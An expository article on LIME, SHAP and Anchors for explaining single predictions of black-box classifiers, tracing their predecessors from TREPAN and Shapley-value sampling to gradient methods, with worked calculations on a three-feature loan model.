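# LIME, SHAP and Anchors: explaining single predictions of black-box classifiers, and where the methods came from

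## Explaining one prediction of a black-box classifier

LIME, SHAP and Anchors, published between 2016 and 2018, are methods for explaining why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. All three query the model on altered copies of the input and record how the output changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) returns a short list of weighted features, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the output among the features, and Anchors returns an if-then rule.

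Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, trained a neural network to judge the sentiment of reviews, and it labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive. LIME explains the label by giving each word a weight. The weight for "not" is positive, which could easily mislead a reader who applies it to "not good". An anchor explains the label with a rule that if the sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the model predicts positive, which holds with a probability of at least 0.95 over altered versions of the sentence that keep both words. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) present in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a base value, the expected output when none of the words are known, and adds a positive or negative share for each word to reach the actual output. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*,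 give the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age might add two percentage points, blood pressure add four, and current medication subtract one.

### The vocabulary

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as good and bad loans, usually by computing a score or probability for each class. Its features are the properties it takes as input, such as an applicant's income, the words of a message, or the pixels of a photograph. A black box is a model that someone uses only through its inputs and outputs. Even an engineer who can read every weight of a neural network may treat it as a black box, because she could not work out from millions of weights why it rejected one applicant.

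Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training and don't change the model. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists decision trees, linear regression and rule-based systems as examples. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that had involved explanations, and 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family of methods that gives each feature a number for its part in a prediction. The sample is small, and people who find explanations useful were probably more likely to answer.

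A local explanation covers one prediction, or the model's behaviour near one input, while a global explanation covers the whole model. A feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all for a particular prediction, or the reverse. The argument for local explanations is that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may behave simply near one input, though Ribeiro and colleagues concede that even there it can be extremely non-linear.

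LIME, Anchors and the general form of SHAP are also model-agnostic, meaning they apply to any model that a user can query. Model-specific methods use the internals of one type of model, such as the splits in a decision tree. A developer can use the same model-agnostic method to compare a random forest with a neural network, and it will still work on new kinds of classifier.

### Parts, masks and altered copies

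Many models use inputs that people can't interpret. For example, a text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, and an explanation that refers to the 212th number wouldn't be useful. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, therefore separates the features a model uses from an interpretable representation. This representation recodes the input as parts a person can recognise, each present or absent. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that specifies which parts to keep.

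For text, the parts are words. "This movie is not bad" has five words, so the mask 11111 stands for the original sentence and 11101 stands for "This movie is bad". Five words allow 2⁵ = 32 masks, and each additional word doubles the number. For a photograph, software first divides the picture into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. A mask keeps some patches and hides the others.

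Each altered copy is a perturbation, and the rule for drawing the copies is the perturbation distribution. This rule matters a good deal because a zero in the mask does not specify what replaces the hidden part. The 2016 LIME paper greys out a hidden patch. The 2018 Anchors paper lays the kept patches over a different photograph, and in text it swaps a missing word for a random one of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. The composite pictures look bizarre but can be informative. When Ribeiro and colleagues kept only certain patches of a beagle, the image classifier Inception-V3 still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% on composites that lacked the dog's legs or placed it underwater.

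The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model relies on the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot convey.

### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, labelled examples that they set aside before training. Accuracy doesn't show which evidence the model used, so a model can score well by relying on accidental features of the training examples that the held-out examples share. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test sets often share such features, so accuracy stays high until the model is given data from another source. Their examples include an image model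 that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays.

The LIME paper measured such a gap with a classifier that told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was trained on posts from old internet newsgroups, and a second version was trained after removing many of the features that would not carry over to new text. On held-out newsgroup posts, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%. On a new test set of 819 web pages about each topic, the original scored 57.3%, not far above guessing, and the cleaned version 69.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse model. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", a word from the message headers that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

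Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, trained classifiers on five collections of medical speech recordings, in some runs using only the stretches without speech. One collection, TORGO, contains recordings of speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control that affects speech. With a common set of 88 acoustic features, the F1 score on speakers absent from training was 0.82 for the full recordings and 0.90 for the silences alone (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, indicated that loudness was the main evidence, and loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker.

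It can also be a symptom, since dysarthria alters the volume of speech. The explanation alone could not have settled the matter, and the main evidence is the result on silence. That result calls for some caution too, because TORGO has fifteen speakers, so a held-out fifth is about three people. In a collection of Parkinson's recordings, the same comparison went the other way, with 0.74 for full audio and 0.59 for silence. In the newsgroup case, too, the explanation only listed "Posting", and somebody had to know that the word has nothing to do with atheism.

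### A loan model with three features

A very small classifier makes it possible to check explanations by hand. Suppose a lender's model looks at three yes-or-no features of an applicant: steady income (A), savings (B) and a guarantor (C), someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot. The model outputs 1, approve, if the applicant has steady income and also has savings or a guarantor. Otherwise it outputs 0. In symbols,

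f = A and (B or C).

The applicant has all three, and the model approves her. A removed feature counts as absent, so the mask 101 stands for an applicant with steady income and a guarantor but no savings. Three features give eight masks:

| Mask (A, B, C) | Features kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 110 | A, B | 1 |
| 101 | A, C | 1 |
| 011 | B, C | 0 |
| 100 | A | 0 |
| 010 | B | 0 |
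| 001 | C | 0 |
| 000 | none | 0 |

A table like this, which assigns an output to every subset of known features, is a value function. This one is easy to fill in because "absent" has an obvious meaning, which it often lacks with real data. For example, removing an income of $48,000 could mean replacing it with zero, the average income, the income of a random applicant, or an income that fits the rest of the file, and each choice can produce a different table.

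In this example, savings and a guarantor can substitute for each other. The application is still approved if one is missing, but not if both are, so it is not obvious how much each contributes to the approval.

### Three questions about one prediction

"Why did the model approve her?" is several questions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) tabulates a long list of things that users ask about an output, including which training examples influenced it most and what small change to the input would reverse it. Three questions matter for LIME, SHAP and Anchors:

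1. How does the output change near this input?
2. How should one divide the output among the features?
3. Which features suffice for the output, whatever the others are?

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, worked on the first: in which direction would a small move of the data point affect the prediction most? It is easy to confuse this with the second question, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, have a good example of why one should not. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

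C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂.

An extra dollar in the second investment adds $10 and an extra dollar in the first adds $1.05, so the second matters more to someone deciding where to put new money. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper misprints the last figure as $1,000). The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution to the total, while the second ranks higher by return per extra dollar, and both rankings are correct.

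Ancona and colleagues call answers to the first question "local" and answers to the second "global". These terms can be confusing because both kinds of answer can concern a single input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction between changing features slightly and switching them off entirely, but counts both as local explanation.

The second question needs a starting point, because dividing an output among features means dividing the difference between that output and another one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the choice of starting point can change the division, using the model f = x₁·x₂ and the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Measured from (0, 0), each feature gets one half, because neither has any effect without the other. If the starting point is (1, 0) instead, the second feature gets the full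 1, because it is the only one that changed. Both answers are correct. For the loan applicant, the starting point is the last row of the table, where she has none of the three features and the output is 0, so the question is how to split an output of 1 among them.

It is hard to say which question LIME addresses. It gives more weight to altered copies close to the original, which suggests the first question, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, group it with methods that compute variants of a gradient, the list of slopes at a point. But it removes whole words and patches, which are not small changes, and Lundberg and Lee class it with SHAP among methods whose feature effects add up to approximate the output. The paper that introduced LIME does not resolve this, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects that it never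 defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm serves as its own definition of importance. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, extend the complaint to feature attribution in general. The methods all address which features are important for a prediction, yet they give very different answers, so they cannot all be making the same idea precise. Sarpong and Commey's example partly defends the methods, since those with different starting points should disagree, but this only helps a user who knows which starting point a method took.

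In the strict version of the third question, the explanation is a local sufficient reason, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines as a set of features that, when fixed at their actual values, keep the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. Anchors relaxes this by requiring the prediction to stay the same only for a large share of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule. That share is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

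Bordt and colleagues count anchors among the few explanations with a clear interpretation, partly because a user can tell where the rule stops applying. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for a model that predicts whether a loan will turn out bad, using data from the Lending Club website. For one prediction of a bad loan, the anchor was "FICO score ≤ 649" (FICO is an American credit score). For a prediction of a good loan, it was a score between 649 and 699 and an amount between $5,400 and $10,000. An applicant with a score of 660 who wants $20,000 meets neither rule, so the two anchors don't show what the model would predict for her.

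## Explanation methods before LIME, 1996 to 2016

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all had predecessors that treated the model as a black box. One appeared in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where Craven and Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin-Madison used a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the research.

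### A tree that imitates the whole network

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests that a person can read. Most tree-building algorithms learn only from the training examples, so after several splits they have few examples left for choosing the next test. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, avoids this by generating new inputs and labeling them with the neural network it is explaining. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, and the inputs must satisfy the tests higher up the branch. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

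TREPAN extends the tree wherever the gain in agreement could be greatest. It scores each node by

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A node that receives 10% of the inputs and gets half of them wrong scores 0.05, so it comes before a node that receives 40% and gets a tenth wrong, which scores 0.04. A test can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions". The loan model would need only two tests: steady income, and then at least one of savings and a guarantor.

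Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the training data:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

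The trees were also small. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's had 10 internal nodes on average and C4.5's had 155.

Fidelity matters more than accuracy to someone who wants to understand a single case. On the promoter task, the tree's prediction differed from the network's on one example in seven, so for those examples the tree explains a prediction the network did not make. A larger tree might match the network more often, but it would be harder to read.

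Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN only needs to query the network, so it would also work on other opaque models. Model-agnostic explanation is therefore at least twenty years older than LIME, though this early form explained the whole model rather than single predictions.

### Removing one feature at a time

Some classifiers come with explanations of single predictions. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class, so the logarithm of its formula is a sum with one term per feature. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of a Titanic passenger. The average chance of survival was 32%, and the model gave this passenger 67%. Being female raised her chance, while travelling third class lowered it and being an adult lowered it slightly.

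In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko at the University of Ljubljana published a way to get a similar list from any classifier. Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine published another that year in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*. Both methods define a feature's contribution as the model's prediction minus its average prediction when that feature varies and the others stay fixed.

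Lemaire's group probably worked in the telecoms industry. *K-moyennes contraintes par un classifieur*, a 2012 paper on marketing campaigns by Lemaire, Creff and Clérot, gives Lemaire's address as Orange Labs in Lannion, part of the French telecoms company Orange. The address dates from four years after the method, but both papers concern how a company should approach its customers.

Removing one feature at a time fails when features can substitute for each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Hiding the first input leaves the result at 1, because the second input guarantees it, so the first input's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The second input's contribution is 0 for the same reason, so according to this explanation neither input affected the result.

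The loan model has the same problem, so the applicant's savings and her guarantor both get zero. Real data contain many similar redundancies, such as two medical tests for the same condition. According to the description of *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, a later software package with both of the Ljubljana group's methods, the faster, one-at-a-time method may miss explanations that the model expresses redundantly.

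### The Shapley value

To see the effect of a feature that can substitute for another, one has to remove features in combination and then divide their joint effect among them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such divisions in 1953, as part of cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together.

A game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which gives the worth of every subset of players, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty set. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the total rises when she joins. The amount depends on who joined before her, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders. For the loan applicant the players are steady income (A), savings (B) and a guarantor (C), and the earlier table of eight masks gives the worth of each subset:

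| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Steady income gets two thirds of the credit, and savings and the guarantor get a sixth each. One can avoid listing the orders by summing over subsets instead:

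φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain player i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Savings add something only to the subset {A}, so their value is 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, as in the table.

Shapley justified the rule with four axioms:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of all the players together.
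2. Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them get equal shares.
3. Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
4. Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of her shares in those two.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four. The first three sound fair, but they allow many divisions. In the loan example, they would allow A to take all the credit, or B and C to take half each and leave A with nothing.

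Additivity determines each player's share. The loan game equals the sum of two simpler games, one that has value 1 when A and B are both present and one that has value 1 when A and C are both present, minus a third that has value 1 when all three are present. In each of these simpler games, the other axioms require the necessary players to split the 1 equally. A therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

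Additivity is a less obvious requirement for an explanation than efficiency, the requirement that its parts add up. Pintér's *Regression games* instead uses axioms that Young proposed in 1985. These are efficiency, symmetry and a requirement that a variable should get more credit in one model than in another if it contributes more there. They also lead to the Shapley value, so someone who doubts additivity may still have a reason to accept the result.

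### A prediction as a cooperative game

The axioms determine how to divide a value function, but applying them first requires defining the classifier's output when only some of the features are known. Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, retrained the classifier on each subset of the features. This requires the training data and a lot of computing, and the outputs come from many different classifiers instead of the one in use.

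In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the trained classifier without retraining it. To hide a feature, they averaged the output over all its possible values, counting each value equally. They defined the worth of a subset S of features, Δ(S), as the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others are hidden, minus the average output when every feature is hidden.

In "1 OR 1", hiding both inputs leaves four equally likely combinations, three of which give 1, so the average is 3/4. Knowing either input raises it to 1. Therefore

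Δ({1}) = Δ({2}) = Δ({1, 2}) = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

Whichever input comes first adds 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/8, so the two shares together account for the full difference between 3/4 and 1.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated these figures from what they call interactions. Each input alone has an effect of 1/4, and the two together also have an effect of 1/4, so the interaction between them is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. Splitting this interaction equally leaves each input with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. They proved that this procedure always produces the Shapley value.

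Even with the same model, applicant and formula, the result depends heavily on how one hides a feature. In the loan table a hidden feature counts as absent, and the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rule a hidden feature is present half the time, the average output with every feature hidden is 3/8, and the shares become 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued that counting all values equally avoids assumptions about which values matter, but it also means querying the model on combinations that may never occur in practice.

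### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation is rarely feasible. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and each subset requires an average over all the values of the hidden features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated the value by sampling. To find the contribution of feature i to the prediction for an input x, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input y.
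2. Make a copy of y in which feature i, and every feature before it in the order, takes its value from x.
3. Make a second copy that is identical except that feature i keeps its value from y.
4. Query the model on both copies and record the difference.

The average of the differences approaches the exact Shapley value as the number of samples grows. The method needs neither retraining nor the original training data.

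The number of samples needed per feature for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of features. In the worst case, it takes about 65,000 samples per feature, or 130,000 queries at two per sample, to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value. Outputs usually vary less than the worst case allows, and in the experiments about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time. But for a data set on heart arrhythmia with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour.

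The experiments also included deliberately bad models. One was a support vector machine, a type of classifier, that had overfitted random data. The method assigned sizeable contributions to features that had no real connection with the outcome. This was correct because the model did use those features, and an explanation of this kind describes what the model learned, including its mistakes.

The 2010 paper's only evidence that the explanations help people is a remark that oncologists found them very useful. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the method to regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, and ran a controlled experiment with 122 participants. The results suggested that the explanations improved people's understanding of the model. Both were at the University of Ljubljana,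 where Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues give their address as the Laboratory for Cognitive Modeling in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (2013).

### Dividing credit in regression

Long before this, statisticians had averaged over the orders in which variables can be added to a regression model, to measure how much each contributes to the model as a whole. When variables are correlated, the amount one adds to R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains, depends on which others are already in the model. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value to divide R² among the variables, because under correlation the usual methods can give a useful variable a negative contribution.

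Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the averaging to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold and writes that Lipovetsky and Conklin "reinvented" it. Pintér adds that Chevan and Sutherland used the Shapley value in 1991 without recognising it, which Stufken pointed out a year later. Several people arrived at the same rule independently, which is some evidence that it is natural, though it doesn't show that the rule is right for every purpose.

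Grömping also analyses how a variable with a coefficient of zero, which the regression formula doesn't use, can still receive credit. This property later causes trouble for SHAP. Suppose the outcome depends only on X₂, apart from noise, and X₁ has a correlation of 0.6 with X₂. On its own, X₁ explains 0.6² = 36% of the variation that the full model explains. Added after X₂, it explains nothing more. X₁ gets the average of these two figures, 18% of the credit, and X₂ gets 82%.

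Some statisticians regard this as a defect, and Feldman proposed weighting the orders unequally so that such a variable gets zero. Grömping replies that whether it is a defect depends on how the variables are causally related. If X₁ influences the outcome through X₂, someone deciding where to intervene has good reason to give X₁ credit, but if X₁ is a by-product of X₂, zero makes more sense. The regression fits the data equally well in both cases, so the fit can't be used to distinguish them.

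Lipovetsky and Conklin appear to have come from market research. Their 2010 article lists their employers as GfK Custom Research North America and MarketTools, though they may have worked elsewhere when the 2001 article appeared. Lipovetsky later wrote that the approach had worked well in projects for commercial companies. Together with Lemaire's work, this evidence suggests that the ideas behind LIME and SHAP did not come only from universities. Both groups published their methods in the open literature.

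In 2016 Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick of Carnegie Mellon University applied the Shapley value to the study of discrimination, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Their example is a moving company that uses software to choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions, so you can't tell from the decisions alone which one the software uses. Datta and colleagues replaced a feature with a random value from the population, independently of the applicant's other features, and measured how the outcome changed. If replacing gender makes no difference while lifting ability stays fixed, the software isn't using gender directly.

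They applied the same replacement to sets of features and averaged the effects with the Shapley value. The method could explain one person's result or a gap between groups, such as the difference in hiring rates between men and women. Lundberg and Lee later placed it in the same family as SHAP, together with the methods from Ljubljana and from Lipovetsky and Conklin.

### Gradients as explanations

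In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens and colleagues explained a prediction without removing any features, by taking the gradient of the predicted probability at the input. The sign of each feature's slope shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. The team worked at three public or non-profit institutions, the Technical University of Berlin, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics and the Fraunhofer institute FIRST.

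Many classifiers output only a label, which has no useful gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth approximation that estimates the probability of a class at any point as the share of nearby training points that the original classifier puts in that class, with closer points counting more. They used the same neighbourhood width everywhere and chose it so that the approximation and the original classifier gave different labels as rarely as possible. On images of handwritten twos and eights, the labels differed for 2% of the test examples.

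An experiment on irises shows why a local explanation can be useful. The classifier separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species, *setosa* and *virginica*. A global ranking of features would show that petal size matters, but the gradients also showed that *setosa* differs from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *virginica* by its larger ones.

In the most demanding test, a model predicted whether each of 6,512 chemical compounds causes mutations in DNA. The model produced probabilities, so Baehrens and colleagues could compute the gradients directly from it rather than from an imitation. When they ranked 142 chemical features by average gradient, nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top. One of them, the epoxide group, raised the predicted risk in most compounds but not in steroids, an exception that chemists had described in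 1983. The gradients for individual compounds showed this exception, which an average over all compounds would have hidden.

The gradient can also be zero at the centre of a cluster, where the probability may peak, even though moving far enough in some direction would change the class. The imitation adds another problem because it is built only from the classifier's labels. Two classifiers that assign the same labels everywhere therefore get identical explanations, even if their confidence about an input differs greatly.

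Baehrens and colleagues warned that building the imitation needs care when there are many features. Ribeiro and colleagues raised this as an objection in 2016, when they compared LIME with the earlier method on text classifiers whose important words they knew. The gradients of the imitation missed many of those words, probably because it is hard to approximate a classifier with so many features everywhere at once. LIME's imitation has to be accurate only near the input being explained.

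## LIME, 2016, a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. The linear model is a surrogate, or imitation, of the black box, and its weights are the explanation. TREPAN had already used a readable model to imitate an opaque one, and the Ljubljana group had hidden features and measured the change in the output. LIME combines the two ideas, gives more weight to copies close to the input, and limits the length of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues insisted on the limit because people can't take in a linear model with thousands of non-zero weights, even if they can inspect each one.

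### The objective

Call the input x and an altered copy z, and let z′ be the mask that says which parts of x the copy keeps. The black box f gives the probability of the class in question, and g is the surrogate, which sees only the mask. LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where g ranges over some family of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The family could contain short decision trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues used only linear models, which give each part a weight and add up the weights of the parts present. For these, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

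L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

The factor πₓ(z) is the proximity kernel, which makes errors on close copies cost more:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel's width. A copy identical to the original has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has weight 0.02.

The penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more, so it limits the explanation to K parts, where K is chosen by the user.

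### The algorithm

To explain one prediction, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Split the input into parts, such as words or patches.
2. Draw a mask by choosing at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
3. Rebuild an input from the mask and query the classifier on it.
4. Store the mask, the output and the kernel weight, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N copies.
5. Choose K parts with the Lasso.
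6. Fit the weights of those K parts by least squares, with each copy counting according to its kernel weight.

The Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty every weight is zero, and as the penalty falls, features enter the model one after another. LIME lowers the penalty until K features have entered. It uses this shortcut because finding the best set of K features would mean comparing too many combinations. In a short demonstration paper from the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues also allow other ways of choosing the features, such as adding the most useful one at each step.

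LIME spends most of its running time querying the classifier. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, it took about three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

If there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Inception a picture, and its top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, so the top answer was wrong. The patches with positive weight for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such an explanation should raise a user's trust in the classifier, because it shows that the mistake was reasonable.

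### The loan applicant

The loan model has three features and therefore only eight masks, so one can query every mask instead of sampling and keep all three features in the surrogate. The squared distance D² is the number of features removed. The surrogate includes a constant term, as in the released software, although the formula in the paper has none.

If all eight masks count equally, each feature's weight is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. The model approves three of the four masks with steady income and none of the four without it, so steady income gets 0.75. It approves two of the four masks with savings and one of the four without, so savings get 0.25. The guarantor has the same counts as savings and also gets 0.25. The constant is −0.25.

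If the kernel instead halves a mask's weight for every feature removed, which corresponds to a width σ of about 1.2, the masks that include steady income have a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 9/4, of which the approved masks contribute 2. Steady income therefore gets a coefficient of 2 ÷ 9/4 = 8/9. The weighted average output is 6/9 with savings and 4/9 without, so savings get a coefficient of 2/9, and the guarantor again gets the same. The constant becomes −8/27.

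| Mask (A, B, C) | Model's output | Kernel weight | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, halving kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 110 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 101 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 011 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 010 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 001 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 000 | 0 | 1/8 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Steady income gets a weight of 0.75 in one calculation and 0.89 in the other, although the model, the applicant and the masks are the same. As the kernel narrows further, the weights for steady income, savings and the guarantor approach 1, 0 and 0, the same result as removing one feature at a time. The kernel's width therefore determines how much weight goes to features that can substitute for each other, and the loan model provides no basis for choosing the width. The effect can be larger in practice. According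 to the documentation of ELI5, a software package with its own version of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

The weights also need not add up to the output. With the halving kernel, the surrogate's value for the applicant is 28/27, or 1.037, while the model's output is 1. The three weights sum to 4/3, but the output rises by only 1 from an applicant with nothing to this one. Least squares minimizes the total error over all the masks, so the surrogate need not be exact at any of them, even the original input. With equal weights the surrogate happens to be exact for the applicant, but its weights sum to 1.25. A LIME weight therefore can't be read as a share of the prediction. Neither calculation gives the Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, though Lundberg and Lee later found a kernel that does.

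The largest error is on the applicant who has only a steady income. The model rejects her, but the surrogate gives her 0.59, which looks like a narrow approval. A weighted sum can't express the rule that an applicant needs at least one of savings and a guarantor. According to its documentation, the LIME package returns two numbers that can reveal such a problem: the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and R², here the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. For the loan model, R² is 0.73 with equal weights and 0.82 with the halving kernel.

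Capping the length of an explanation can also hide a feature. With K = 2, the explanation has to include steady income and either savings or the guarantor. Savings and the guarantor are tied, so with sampled masks, chance would decide which one the applicant sees.

### Text, images and tables

For text, the software makes copies with words deleted, and by default it deletes every occurrence of a word at once. It measures a copy's distance from the original by the angle between their masks (cosine distance), which depends only on the share of words the copy keeps. With the default width, a copy of "This movie is not bad" missing one word has a weight of 0.91, and a copy with only one word left has a weight of 0.09.

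*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introductory article by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), illustrates the image version with a photograph of a tree frog holding a heart. Inception's three most likely classes were tree frog, pool table and balloon. The frog's face was the main evidence for "tree frog". The frog's hands and eyes look a little like billiard balls on green cloth, which accounts for "pool table", and the heart resembles a red balloon.

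By default, the released software fills each hidden patch with its own average colour instead of grey. It also chooses which patches to hide differently from the paper, giving each patch an even chance of being hidden, so nearly every copy lacks about half the picture. With 50 patches, a copy keeps at least 40 of them only about once in 84,000 draws, and the software makes 1,000 copies by default. The kernel gives more weight to copies closer to the original, but the sample may not contain any that are really close.

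None of the experiments in the 2016 paper used a table of numbers, so the released code is the best guide to how LIME handles that kind of data. The code divides each numerical feature into quarters at the quartiles of the training data. If an applicant earns $48,000 and her quarter runs from $40,000 to $55,000, the part in her explanation is "income between $40,000 and $55,000". To make a copy, the code goes through the columns separately, picking a quarter according to its frequency in the training data and drawing a number from within it. The mask has a one for that column if the number falls in the applicant's quarter. For a categorical feature, such as type of employment, the code draws a value according to its frequency in the training data, and the mask has a one if the value matches hers.

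The copies therefore come from the whole range of the training data, and each numerical feature matches the applicant's only about one time in four. Only the kernel makes the explanation local, and by default it does so weakly. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and the code takes the square root of the exponential kernel. A copy that matches the applicant on no feature at all then has a weight of

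exp(−1 / (2 × 0.75²)) = 0.41,

however many features there are. It counts 41% as much as the applicant's own row.

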